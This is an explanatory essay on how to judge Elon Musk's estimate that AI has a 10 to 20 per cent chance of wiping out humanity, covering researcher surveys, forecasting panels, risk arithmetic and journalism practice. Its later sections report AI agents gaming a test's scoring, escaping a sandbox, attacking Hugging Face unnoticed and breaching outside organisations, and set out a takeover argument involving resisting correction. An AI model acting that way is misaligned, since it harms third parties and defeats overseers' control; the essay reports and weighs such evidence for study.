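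Musk's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent looks similar to these answers, but the survey's main question set no deadline and counted disempowerment as well as extinction. Musk's period ends between 2030 and 2035, some years before the date by which the researchers gave machines a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at everything. AI could become dangerous before then, so the survey doesn't contradict his date, but it doesn't support it either. The warning he gave in Riyadh, that AI might "go bad", is much closer to what the researchers said.

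The same researchers disagreed about how fast AI should develop. When AI Impacts asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent chose a faster one, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Opinion may have shifted after the events of that summer, but the two surveys had different questions and respondents.

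### Wording and missing answers

Critics have complained that the questions encourage people to think about extinction. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the survey asked every respondent about the subject in two different ways, and that it used four exact wordings in all. In 2023 the median answer was 5 per cent for three of the wordings and 10 per cent for the other.

That is a reasonable defence of the rough size of the figure. But the wording with the higher median covered only disasters caused by people's inability to control AI. These are a subset of those in the general question, so they can't be more likely. Different people answered the two versions, and some of the gap may be due to chance. The result still suggests that naming a cause makes a disaster seem more probable.

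Wording has a much bigger effect on the answers about timing. Researchers in the 2024 round gave machines an even chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Those asked when machines could fully automate every *occupation* gave 2098. The dates are 56 years apart even though the two achievements sound nearly the same, and AI Impacts couldn't fully explain why. If researchers' answers depend this much on wording, they probably don't have a settled estimate of the probability of extinction either.

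The low response rate is a separate problem. If worried researchers are keener to answer, the results will exaggerate the worry. Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on keeping AI under human control, discussed this in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, where he considered the possibility that worried people were three times as likely to reply. The effect is easy to work out. If a share s of respondents are worried, and worried people are k times as likely to respond, then

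true share = (s ÷ k) ÷ (s ÷ k + 1 − s)

In the 2024 round, 51 per cent of respondents put the risk at 10 per cent or more. With k = 3, the true share would be 0.17 ÷ (0.17 + 0.49), or about 26 per cent. Even with a strong bias of this kind, about a quarter of the field would give an estimate at least as high as Musk's lower figure. The bias could also go the other way. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the sample because those companies publish less than they used to, and that some of the most worried people work there.

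### What worries researchers most

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about 3 per cent named existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1).

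Karanam's subtitle answers the question in the title with "Our survey suggests not", but the data don't support that. A person who is most worried about misinformation may also think there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction, and the survey didn't ask about that. In the AI Impacts survey, which did ask about each danger separately, 46 per cent said that a very powerful AI with badly chosen goals deserved substantial or extreme concern. False information came well ahead there too, at 83 per cent.

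The 3 per cent also depends on how Karanam, the main coder, sorted 3,718 free-text answers. Other categories covered worries about alignment and control (4 per cent), advanced AI (2 per cent) and disempowerment (1 per cent). Together with the 3 per cent, these total about 10 per cent at most, because one answer could fall into several categories. Karanam gives no response rate, so it is hard to tell whether this sample is more or less representative than the AI Impacts sample.

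Still, according to the survey, extinction isn't the main worry of most AI researchers, though anyone who learned about them from the coverage of Coxon's resignation would expect it to be.

### Forecasters and expert panels

AI researchers have no special training in prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make forecasts more accurate, tried to combine subject knowledge with forecasting skill in a 2022 tournament. It recruited 169 people, about half of them specialists in various dangers and half *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. They made estimates, then spent months arguing in teams and revising them.

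In a forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent, a gap Kauk describes as roughly a factor of ten. The two groups discussed their forecasts for months, with prizes for good arguments, but the gap hardly narrowed. The superforecasters have the better record, but they earned it on questions that resolved within a year or two, and nobody knows whether their skill carries over to an unprecedented event decades away. The tournament also ended around the time ChatGPT came out, so the forecasts do not reflect later developments in AI.

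The institute now runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and scores their short-term predictions as they come due, which should eventually show whose judgement to trust. Portfolio reports that, so far, the median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI laboratories do. This matters for judging Amodei and Altman, because their warnings depend on AI becoming enormously powerful soon.

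The forum post *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* records a correction to one of the panel's results. The institute had presented 23 per cent as the probability of very rapid AI progress by 2030. The average expert had actually predicted that, in 2030, 23 per cent of the panel would choose the "rapid" scenario as the closest match to reality. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still give that answer if they expected 23 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid".

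In late spring 2026 the institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article calls the institute's polls the best attempt available. The article says that nobody knows whether AI will kill us all and that it probably won't, though the odds are disturbingly high.

"Catastrophe" can mean far less than that. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds (a Delphi study). They thought that if business went on as usual, 18 of the risks each had a more than 10 per cent chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Their examples of a catastrophic outcome were a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion. A million people is about one in 8,000 of the world's population, and a bad enough software failure could cost $100 billion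 without killing anyone. A headline writer could easily set this "more than 10 per cent" beside Musk's figure, though the two refer to very different outcomes.

### What a median hides

If five researchers put the risk at 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 per cent, and another five put it at 0, 1, 10, 50 and 90 per cent, both groups have a median of 10 per cent, even though the second group disagrees much more.

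The real answers look more like the second group's. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles for December 2024: a quarter of researchers said 1 per cent or less, half said 10 per cent or less, and the top quarter said between 25 and 100 per cent. He concludes that outsiders can usually trust an expert consensus but that there isn't one here. That seems right about the size of the risk, but roughly three-quarters of respondents agree that it is at least 1 per cent, and few people would call a 1 per cent chance of such a disaster negligible.

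It also matters whether a reporter quotes the median or the mean. If someone thinks every researcher is equally likely to be right, the mean is the better guide, because a researcher picked at random would on average answer 18 per cent. If they suspect that the people who answered 90 or 100 per cent hadn't thought about it carefully, the median is safer. Readers can't learn from either number that the answers run from one end of the scale to the other.

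### The famous 10 per cent

In September 2026 two well-known specialists gave figures close to the survey's median. Evan Hubinger put the risk at more than 10 per cent within a decade. He described present chatbots as a low extinction risk but was worried about superintelligence that emerges when AI improves itself. The same week, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate".

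Others gave higher estimates. According to *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 per cent, which he called absurdly high, in an interview described by SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

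These figures cover different periods, so comparing them directly is misleading. If the danger were the same every year, a probability p over t years would correspond to

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/t)

| Who | Stated chance | Period | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2025 | 10–20% | 5 to 10 years | 1.0–4.4% |
| Hinton, by 2025 | 10–20% | 30 years | 0.4–0.7% |
| Hinton, 2026 | about 10% | 10 years | 1.0% |
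| Hubinger, 2026 | more than 10% | 10 years | more than 1.0% |
| Williams, 2026 | 70%, without regulation or a slowdown | 3 years | 33% |
| Irving, 2026 | about 50% | not stated | cannot be worked out |

Hinton's earlier figure comes from *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025). His estimate fell from "10 to 20" to "10", but the period it covers shrank from three decades to one, so the later estimate implies a higher risk each year. The last column is only a common scale for comparing estimates, because the danger from AI presumably isn't constant. On that scale, Musk's lowest figure matches Hinton's and Hubinger's, and his highest is about four times as high.

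Agreement among several people on 10 per cent may not add much evidence, because they may have influenced one another. In November 2026, Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 AI language models. The median answer was 10 per cent, and 90 per cent of the models gave answers between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating what people had written, including published polls, and 18 per cent of their explanations referred to surveys or experts. People read the same polls, so a researcher who has seen 10 per cent many times may likewise offer it when a journalist asks.

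The people who gave figures that month also aren't a fair sample of specialists. Nanda and Irving spoke in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. Palisade says that it found interviewees through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to agree, and that safety teams are over-represented. Specialists who think the risk is tiny have less reason to give an interview about it, but there are plenty of them. Three of the five experts in Snoswell and colleagues' article said that AI was not an existential risk, and Yann LeCun dismisses the percentages as gut feelings.

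Hinton agrees with LeCun about that much. Anyone who estimates such a probability, he told CNN, is "really just making a wild guess".

### Whether a guess can guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should ignore estimates of the probability of existential risk from AI. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways someone might justify such an estimate.

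Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction. The first is to count similar events, as an insurer counts house fires, but no species has built something cleverer than itself before, and people disagree about what would count as similar. The second is to calculate from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but nobody has such a theory for AI. The third is personal judgement. Forecasters can show that their judgement is good by being right repeatedly, but they can't do this for an event that happens at most once, so nobody can tell a skilled estimate of extinction from an unskilled one. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a government that restricts people's freedom because of such an estimate can't give them a reason they ought to accept.

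Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who study the social effects of technology, add that numerical risk estimates can do harm by looking scientific. Among the academic papers they reviewed, one put the remaining risk from badly aligned AI at about 0.05 per cent if developers built on language models. Another put the chance of human-level AI within a few years at 5 per cent. They argue that such figures make a writer look like an expert, and that a writer who claims some measure would cut the risk by a given percentage is implicitly telling readers to adopt it.

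One reply is that policy rarely depends on the exact figure. In a comment under Hanania's article, a reader argued that a 2 per cent and a 17 per cent chance of extinction call for much the same response, namely reducing the risk by a factor of hundreds or more. That is true of some measures and false of others, as a rough calculation shows. A measure is worth its cost C if

p × r × L > C

where p is the probability of disaster, r the share of the risk the measure removes and L the loss if disaster strikes. Take a measure that would halve the risk. At p = 2 per cent it is worth up to 1 per cent of L, and at 17 per cent it is worth up to 8.5 per cent. A safety test that costs a thousandth of L passes easily in both cases. A long halt to AI research that costs 5 per cent of L passes only in the second. Governments can therefore require testing without settling p(doom), but they can't avoid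 the argument about it when they consider a long pause.

A government that does nothing is also guessing that the risk is small enough to accept, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to inaction too. They would answer that a free society should put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, but this is a political principle rather than a finding about AI. It will not persuade someone who thinks the burden should fall on companies that impose a risk on everybody else.

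Comments on Hanania's article also note that some people may give a low probability because they expect governments to step in. If so, their low figures are not a reason for governments to stay out. Williams's estimate of 70 per cent is clearer than most because he said what he was assuming.

### The peer-reviewed case

*AI going rogue?*, by Bareis and colleagues, reviews the arguments in academic articles on existential risk from AI. On 27 September 2024 the researchers searched two large databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for articles that combined AI with phrases such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". They found 233. After removing 45 duplicates, they read the abstracts of the rest, kept 110 for full reading and then discarded 29 that didn't fit. At least two of the three researchers read each of the remaining 81.

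Bareis and colleagues found bold claims in the articles, often without evidence. Many articles assumed that AI would eventually become conscious or self-aware, and many were vague about what human-level AI would be. Almost none discussed the chips, electricity, money and political conditions that AI needs to develop. One exception was the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that limits on hardware and research would slow any runaway improvement and that "extraordinary claims" require "correspondingly extraordinary evidence". Bareis and colleagues conclude that most of the predicted disasters are speculation that policymakers shouldn't prioritise.

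This is a reason not to assume that peer review has established the danger, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, because a weak argument can still have a true conclusion. The three researchers interpreted the articles and reported what "many" or "some" of them did, without counting how many had each fault, so a reader can't tell by how much the weak papers outnumber the careful ones.

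The criticism about assuming machine consciousness is fair for the papers that do so, but it does not undermine the usual argument that AI poses an extinction risk. Swoboda and colleagues set out that argument step by step, and no step requires an AI to feel or be aware of anything, only to pursue a goal effectively.

The search also missed a lot. Much AI research first appears in preprints and company reports, which those databases mostly leave out, and Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their sources don't cover every scientific view. The search would have missed an experiment in which a model deceives its testers unless the paper contained one of the alarming phrases. Such phrases are more common in philosophical essays than in laboratory reports, so the search probably favoured speculative work. It ended in September 2024, almost two years before the incidents that now provide some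 of the strongest evidence.

### Which steps have evidence

The argument Swoboda and colleagues describe has five steps. First, people fail to specify exactly what they want an AI to do. The AI then seeks things that help with almost any goal, such as resources and its own survival. It improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. It resists when people try to correct it. Finally, people can't regain control.

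The first step now has good support. In July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack. According to SMARTmania's summary of an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two safety groups, the agents did this mainly to find out how the test was scored and to trick it. OpenAI wanted to measure their hacking skill, but they pursued the score instead, which is the sort of mismatch the argument predicts. Insider.gr reported that the OpenAI researchers running the test didn't know about the attack at the time, and that other companies soon disclosed similar incidents. One was Anthropic, whose models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported that month.

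The evidence on the second step is mixed. The agents did seek access to computers and the open internet that nobody had given them. But they also sacrificed copies of themselves, which counts against a simple drive for self-preservation. This does fit the more careful version of the theory, in which an AI preserves itself only as far as this serves its goal. The agents were also being tested for hacking, so it isn't surprising that they hacked, and an agent whose job is to book flights might behave differently.

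On the third step, AI systems already help improve AI. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* mentions the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that proposes and tests changes to itself, including changes that make it better at making changes. The paper adds that such results don't by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. Hubinger says the process is moving faster than Anthropic expected, but outsiders can't inspect the work he describes. Thorstad's objection about hardware and diminishing returns therefore remains unresolved.

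The July attack is weaker evidence about the fourth step than it may seem. The agents escaped notice for a time, but that is different from resisting correction once people have noticed, and OpenAI did contain them.

Nobody has observed the fifth step. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to write, concluded that the AI systems then in use could not take control of humanity, according to International Business Times. The report came out five months before the Hugging Face attack, but breaking into one company is still very far from overpowering every government. However, AI might not need to overpower anyone. David Krueger, who runs Evitable, a non-profit concerned with large-scale AI risks, told the Los Angeles Times (*Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026) that people are handing over more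 and more power as they let AI automate the economy and make life-or-death decisions in war.

Even the fifth step wouldn't necessarily lead to extinction, because an AI that people can't control might ignore them or keep them alive for its own purposes. Hinton thinks it could kill everyone in countless ways, including engineered viruses and cyberattacks. Part of this has some support, since researchers showed in 2022 that a program for designing medicines could also produce thousands of candidate chemical weapons. But those were only designs on a computer, and a weapon that kills many people is much easier to imagine than one that reaches every community on Earth. The experiment is better evidence for the danger that people will use AI to make weapons, which doesn't depend on AI having its own goals.

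Breaking the risk into steps helps explain why informed people disagree so widely. Someone who gives each of the five steps a 60 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets a total of 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent. At 40 per cent per step the total is about 1 per cent, and at 80 per cent it is about 33 per cent. Fairly modest disagreements about each step can therefore produce a range as wide as the one in the AI Impacts survey. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used a similar method with six steps and estimated the risk at about 5 per cent by 2070. He later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

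Splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the total probability, because people are reluctant to rate any step close to 100 per cent. A single chain of steps also leaves out other routes to disaster. But the method does show roughly how much the July incidents should change a person's estimate. Someone who started at 60 per cent for every step and now puts the first at 95 should raise the total from 8 per cent to about 12. They would need evidence about the later steps to go much higher.

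## How to test a high-profile warning

Musk gave Cruz a probability and a timeframe for the end of humanity, but no reasons. Reporters can still learn a lot about such a claim before deciding whether to print it, and readers can do most of the same checks. Newsrooms and researchers have published useful advice on covering AI, though most of it deals with companies that exaggerate how good their products are.

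### What the guidance covers

In August 2023, the Associated Press (AP) added a chapter on AI to its stylebook, which many American newsrooms follow. Meir's *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook* says AP wants reporters to ask how well a system works and who makes money from it, to check what a company's representatives say about the power of its technology before quoting them, and to avoid writing only about far-off futures. An entry in AP's *AI* advises anyone evaluating claims about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks, to "consider the source and their motivations".

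Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) based *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* on more than 50 articles from five publications. Their post introducing the list, *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism* (AI as Normal Technology), criticises reporters who repeat publicity statements, overuse pictures of robots or play down what AI tools can't do. The same newsletter, at its older address, AI Snake Oil, cites a *Financial Times* article on exam-monitoring software that quoted hardly anyone except the people who made it. An article that reports Musk's warning and quotes only Musk has the same fault.

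The first pitfall on the list is describing AI as acting without human supervision, or implying that it may soon be able to. Avoiding such descriptions was sensible in 2022, but a reporter can't do so and accurately cover what happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without the knowledge of the people running the test. AP's guidance now partly accounts for autonomous AI. *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) lists three additions to that year's edition: "AI slop", "vibe coding" and "AI agent", a term for systems designed to act autonomously on somebody's behalf. None of these additions helps a reporter cover a billionaire's estimate of the odds of extinction.

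### Finding the original words

The campaign group ControlAI quotes Musk as telling Cruz "20% likely, maybe 10%", and then "5 to 10 years". The Singju Post's transcript has a shorter version of the answer. It probably leaves out some words, because it also has Musk calling the glass 80 to 90 per cent full, which leaves 10 to 20 per cent empty, but only the recording can settle this. ControlAI's quotation is also incomplete, because it stops just before the remark about the glass.

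The podcast's own notes don't match either version. Verdict with Ted Cruz's *A Look Inside Elon Musk's Vision* gives "a 10% chance of AI-driven catastrophic scenarios within a decade", which omits the higher figure and replaces annihilation with the vaguer "catastrophic scenarios".

After Cruz repeated the remark on *The View* in September 2026, TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) and La Nouvelle Tribune's *Pour Elon Musk, l'IA a 10 à 20% de chance de détruire* (2026) both dated the podcast to January of that year. It had actually come out in March 2025. Two journalists are unlikely to make the same mistake independently, so one probably copied the other or both relied on a third source.

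News reports can also attribute a figure from an interviewer's question to the person who answered it. In July 2026 Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, asked Musk whether he still saw a 10 to 20 per cent chance that killer robots would end humanity. According to the automated transcript of The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), Musk, who had already said that the risk was "not zero", replied that "in the long run, we're all dead" and talked about the heat death of the universe. The headline of IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* (2026) says that he "accepts" a 20 per cent chance of annihilation, but only Beddoes mentioned a figure in that exchange.

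An automated transcript isn't proof of anyone's exact words either. This one calls OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "Sam Ullman". A reporter can use it to find the right moment in a video, but then has to listen to the recording to check the wording. PolitiQuote, a searchable index of public statements, links each passage to the footage so that reporters can do this.

### Splitting the claim into parts

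A forecast needs an event, a probability and a period before anyone can check it, and it often depends on conditions too. Cruz chose the event when he asked Musk about "killer robots annihilating humanity", and Musk gave the probability. Taken literally, Musk's answer doesn't cover an AI that kills everyone with an engineered virus, though he may well have meant to include that.

Musk has attached much the same number to several different events.

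| When | Event | Chance | Period in the quotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, in Riyadh | AI "goes bad" | 10–20% | None |
| February 2025, in ControlAI's list | "Annihilation" | 20% | None |
| March 2025, to Cruz | Killer robots annihilate humanity | "20% likely, maybe 10%" | 5 to 10 years |
| Undated, in PolitiQuote's index | A "situation like Terminator" | 10% | None |

If these were careful estimates, the chance of AI going bad should be higher than the chance of it killing everyone, because AI could go bad in many ways that leave people alive. Musk also used similar proportions for other subjects in the same interview with Cruz. He said the government's losses were 80 per cent waste and 20 per cent fraud, and later blamed 80 per cent incompetence and 20 per cent malice. "Eighty-twenty" may be his way of saying "mostly". He may still have thought about the odds, but this is a reason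 not to treat the figure as a measurement.

The period is also ambiguous. Musk could have meant that the disaster might come at any time in the next five to ten years, or that it would come between 2030 and 2035.

On the first reading, the formula used earlier to compare specialists' estimates converts Musk's figures into a yearly risk. It works because, if the risk is r every year, the chance of getting through t years is (1 − r)ᵗ. His two figures and the two periods give four possible yearly risks.

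| Total chance | Yearly risk over ten years | Yearly risk over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| 20% | 2.2% | 4.4% |

The same short remark is therefore consistent with yearly risks that differ by a factor of four. If the risk rises as AI gets more powerful, most of the danger would come near the end of the period.

Nobody can say yet whether he was wrong. By the yearly figures, even if the risk had been exactly as high as he said, humanity would have had a chance of about 94 to 98 per cent of getting through the 18 months to September 2026 unharmed. Its survival so far is therefore very weak evidence against him.

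Musk gave Cruz his estimate without conditions, so a listener can't tell whether he was assuming that governments would do nothing or that companies would take sensible precautions. By September 2026, at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, he was saying that the risks would grow unless developers did more about safety, according to Habertürk's *Elon Musk'tan "yapay zekanın insanlığı yok edebileceği" iddialarına esprili yanıt* (2026). His estimate presumably depends on what developers do, but someone would have to ask him to confirm this.

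### Asking for the reasons

Just before the question about killer robots, Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than the smartest human within ten years and that there would eventually be billions of humanoid robots. Cruz asked him about the timing, expressed surprise and moved on to the race with China. Neither Cruz nor his co-host asked why clever machines would kill anyone.

Reporters often skip that question as well. Pulitzer Center's *How To Report Better on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by an investigative reporter, a data journalist and a computer scientist, says that many reporters struggle to cover AI fairly and accurately. Princeton CITP's summary of the guide quotes the AI researcher Abeba Birhane, who complained that reporters tend to repeat whatever a model's producer tells them.

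Musk has since given some reasons. He told Beddoes that people were unlikely to stay in charge of something vastly more intelligent, just as it is hard to imagine chimpanzees in charge of people. At the All-In Summit he gave the example of an AI taking over military systems and ordering a nuclear launch. He also cited the Hugging Face attack as evidence that sufficiently advanced models could escape their restrictions.

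Putting these statements together shows what his estimate depends on. The chance of annihilation is

P(AI far surpasses people) × P(people lose control, if it does) × P(everyone dies, if they lose control)

Suppose, for illustration, that Musk would put each of the first two at 90 per cent. The last must then be between about 12 and 25 per cent to give a total of 10 to 20. He would have to believe there was at least a 75 per cent chance that an AI nobody controlled would leave some people alive. He is optimistic because he thinks a "maximally truth-seeking" and curious AI would probably look after humanity, and he told Beddoes that he had this from his "biological neural net", which appears to mean intuition. He may not have reasoned like this in March 2025, but a reporter who did the calculation would know to ask him whether an uncontrolled AI would leave people alive.

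The nuclear launch in his example could kill millions, but a single launch wouldn't cause human extinction. Most AI researchers don't know how governments control their nuclear weapons, so whether an AI could order a launch is a question for someone who does.

### Checking the speaker

Musk, "in his telling, is a modern-day Cassandra", according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*. In Greek myth, Cassandra foresaw disasters and nobody believed her. In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke, a former American counter-terrorism official, and R.P. Eddy, a former diplomat, named their method of judging warnings after her. They looked for common features in cases where an expert had predicted a disaster in vain, including the flooding of New Orleans and Bernard Madoff's fraud.

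Clarke and Eddy examine the warning, the people who could act on it, the person giving it, and the critics. A disaster that has never happened is easy to dismiss, for example, and a problem that falls between several agencies may have nobody in charge of it. The people who turned out to be right tended to have proven technical expertise, argue from data, question what everyone else took for granted, and feel personally responsible for raising the alarm. Many were difficult to deal with. Critics sometimes had money or reputations at stake, or attacked the person and ignored the data.

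Musk's answer to Cruz does poorly on this test because he offered no data and his expertise covers only part of the question. He is also an unusual Cassandra, since he has 240 million followers on X and senators repeat what he tells them. The book's chapter on AI considers Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent years on the problem.

Clarke and Eddy drew their criteria from warnings that came true, so the criteria call for some caution. Plenty of people who were wrong have also been stubborn, well qualified and data-driven. To find out whether these traits distinguish good warnings from bad ones, a researcher would also need a sample of false alarms. The questions still help people notice when they are ignoring a warning for a bad reason, such as disliking the person who gave it.

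A speaker's record matters most on predictions of the same kind. Musk's estimate for 2030 to 2035 relies on AI improving very fast, and he has given several dates for that improvement. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that in Riyadh he said AI would be able to do anything a human can within a year or two and would match all humans combined about three years later, which means 2028 or 2029. In January 2026 he said 2030, and by July he said "around five years", or about 2031. The predicted date had moved two or three years later in less than two years, so his dates for catastrophe may need to move later as well.

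Elon Musk sells AI, which could have given him reason either to warn about its risks or to play them down. Tesla makes humanoid robots, and telling a senator that robots may kill everyone seems unlikely to help sell them. By July 2026 he had decided to "look on the bright side", a choice that *The Economist* said "conveniently serves his own interests". A reporter who checks motives only when somebody predicts disaster would miss the possible self-interest in his optimism.

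### Comparing with specialists

Garance Burke, who led the work on AP's chapter, told the Reuters Institute (2023) that reporters should build sources among people who audit AI systems, academics who have studied the data, regulators, and the companies' current and former technologists. Reporters can also compare Musk's figure with surveys of AI researchers. The median answer in the most recent survey was 10 per cent, but the question covered a broader disaster and set no deadline.

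Choosing which specialists to quote can create *false balance*, where two sides are presented as having similar support when one has much more. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff described the classic case in 2004, after examining 636 articles on global warming that four leading American newspapers had published between 1988 and 2002. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to the views that people were causing the warming and that it was natural, long after most climate scientists had accepted that people were causing it.

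Telling readers how many experts are on each side doesn't fully solve the problem, because quoting one expert from each side apparently weakens the effect of a lopsided count. In experiments published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how a panel of experts had divided on various questions. Participants who also read a comment from one expert on each side were worse at telling the questions on which the experts agreed from those on which they were divided, even though they had the numbers in front of them.

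Specialists disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, so it would be a mistake to treat that risk exactly like global warming. A reporter who left out those who think the risk is tiny would create a false consensus. But quoting only Musk and Yann LeCun, who dismisses such fears, would suggest two opposing camps, when many researchers give answers in between. It would be more accurate to say that about a quarter of the researchers who answered put the risk at 1 per cent or less and another quarter at 25 per cent or more. Quoting Musk against Mark Zuckerberg, as reporters did in 2017, is worse still, because neither man is a specialist and their quarrel is not evidence of how specialists divide.

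Even specialists' public estimates don't always reflect only their own judgement. In June 2024 Geoffrey Hinton said that he actually put the existential threat at more than 50 per cent but didn't say so because other people thought it was lower, according to ControlAI's list. Adjusting his public estimate towards his colleagues' may have been reasonable, but a reporter who cites that estimate as independent support for theirs counts some of their opinion twice.

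### Prominence and headline

Editors can judge a warning better by what their audience would learn from it than by the size of the disaster. Size can't be the only test, even when the warning is about human extinction, because anybody can make a claim that would be enormously important if it were true. In March 2025 Musk's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent was already five months old, and only the deadline and the killer robots were new. In September 2026 Cruz merely repeated the estimate. The Hugging Face attack deserved far more space than either statement, because people could learn something from it about what AI systems do.

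*The Economist* gave a different reason for covering Musk's predictions, calling them "worth taking seriously" because he is doing more than any other entrepreneur to shape the future. That is a good reason to report what he believes. If the head of an AI company thinks its technology has a one in ten chance of killing everyone, the public should know that he is building it anyway. Beddoes made this point by asking whether he would board one of his rockets at those odds. But such a story is about Musk, so it needs a different headline from one about how dangerous AI is.

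The Spectator's headline, *Elon Musk's AI predictions should terrify us*, tells readers how to feel before they have seen any evidence. TMZ's second headline kept the 20 per cent but left out the 10 per cent and the deadline. An accurate alternative for March 2025 would be "Musk puts chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, without giving reasons", though fewer people would probably click on such a dull headline. A picture of a Terminator beside it would undo much of the improvement, which is one reason robot pictures are on Kapoor and Narayanan's list.

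### How far a warning should move a reader

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI poses a serious danger of extinction, and then hears a warning. How much it should raise the reader's estimate depends on how much more likely the speaker would be to give the warning if the danger were real than if it weren't. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates of the risk.

Imagine 1,000 possible worlds, in 50 of which the danger is real. The speaker gives the warning in 60 per cent of the dangerous worlds, which is 30, and in 20 per cent of the 950 safe ones, which is 190. A reader who hears the warning is in one of those 220 worlds. The danger is real in 30 of them, so the warning should nearly triple her estimate of the risk, from 5 per cent to about 14 per cent.

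Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the danger is real, and the speaker would give the warning 60 per cent of the time whether or not it is. In 1,000 such cases, she would hear the warning in 30 where the danger is real and 570 where it isn't. Since 30 out of 600 is still 5 per cent, she has learned nothing about the danger from the warning, however sincere the speaker is.

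The general rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the *likelihood ratio* is how many times likelier the warning is if the danger is real. In the first example the odds go from 5:95 to 15:95.

Musk's ratio in March 2025 was probably close to 1. He had been giving such warnings since 2014, before there were any powerful systems to observe, and would very likely have answered Cruz the same way whatever the latest research showed. If he had a 95 per cent chance of giving the warning when the danger was real and a 90 per cent chance when it was not, a reader who had put the danger at 5 per cent should raise that to about 5.3 per cent. His admirers could fairly reply that he saw early on how powerful AI would become, but that is evidence about his judgement of AI's progress more than about whether AI will kill anyone.

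A warning from someone who used to disagree is usually worth more. Hinton said in May 2023 that he had once thought AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away. A reader should ask what changed his mind, because it might be evidence she can examine herself, without relying much on Hinton.

Readers are most likely to go wrong by counting repeated reports of one remark as separate warnings. If the first report raises a reader's estimate from 5 to 14 per cent, the second should leave it at 14, because it contains the same remark. If she treated three reports as separate warnings, she would multiply the odds by 3 each time and end up at 59 per cent. With fifty, she would be practically certain. The shared error about January shows that reports in different languages can have a single origin.

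A second warning should count as additional evidence only if the speaker reached it independently. Another warning with a likelihood ratio of 3, from someone who had studied different evidence and never heard the first speaker, would raise the reader's estimate from 14 to about 32 per cent. Few public figures who talk about AI are nearly that independent, because they read one another's essays and quote the same surveys.

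The rule applies to reassurance too. Musk sounded much calmer in July 2026 than he had with Cruz, but he said this was because he couldn't stop AI and might as well enjoy the ride. He would have as much reason to say that if AI were dangerous as if it were safe, so his change of mood is no reason to feel reassured.

### Judging a claim by its source

One mistake is to believe a warning about extinction because the speaker is very rich. Musk's success with Tesla and SpaceX is some evidence that he understands engineering and can judge what a team of engineers will manage to build, but it is hardly any evidence about what an AI nobody controls would do, since no one has experience of that.

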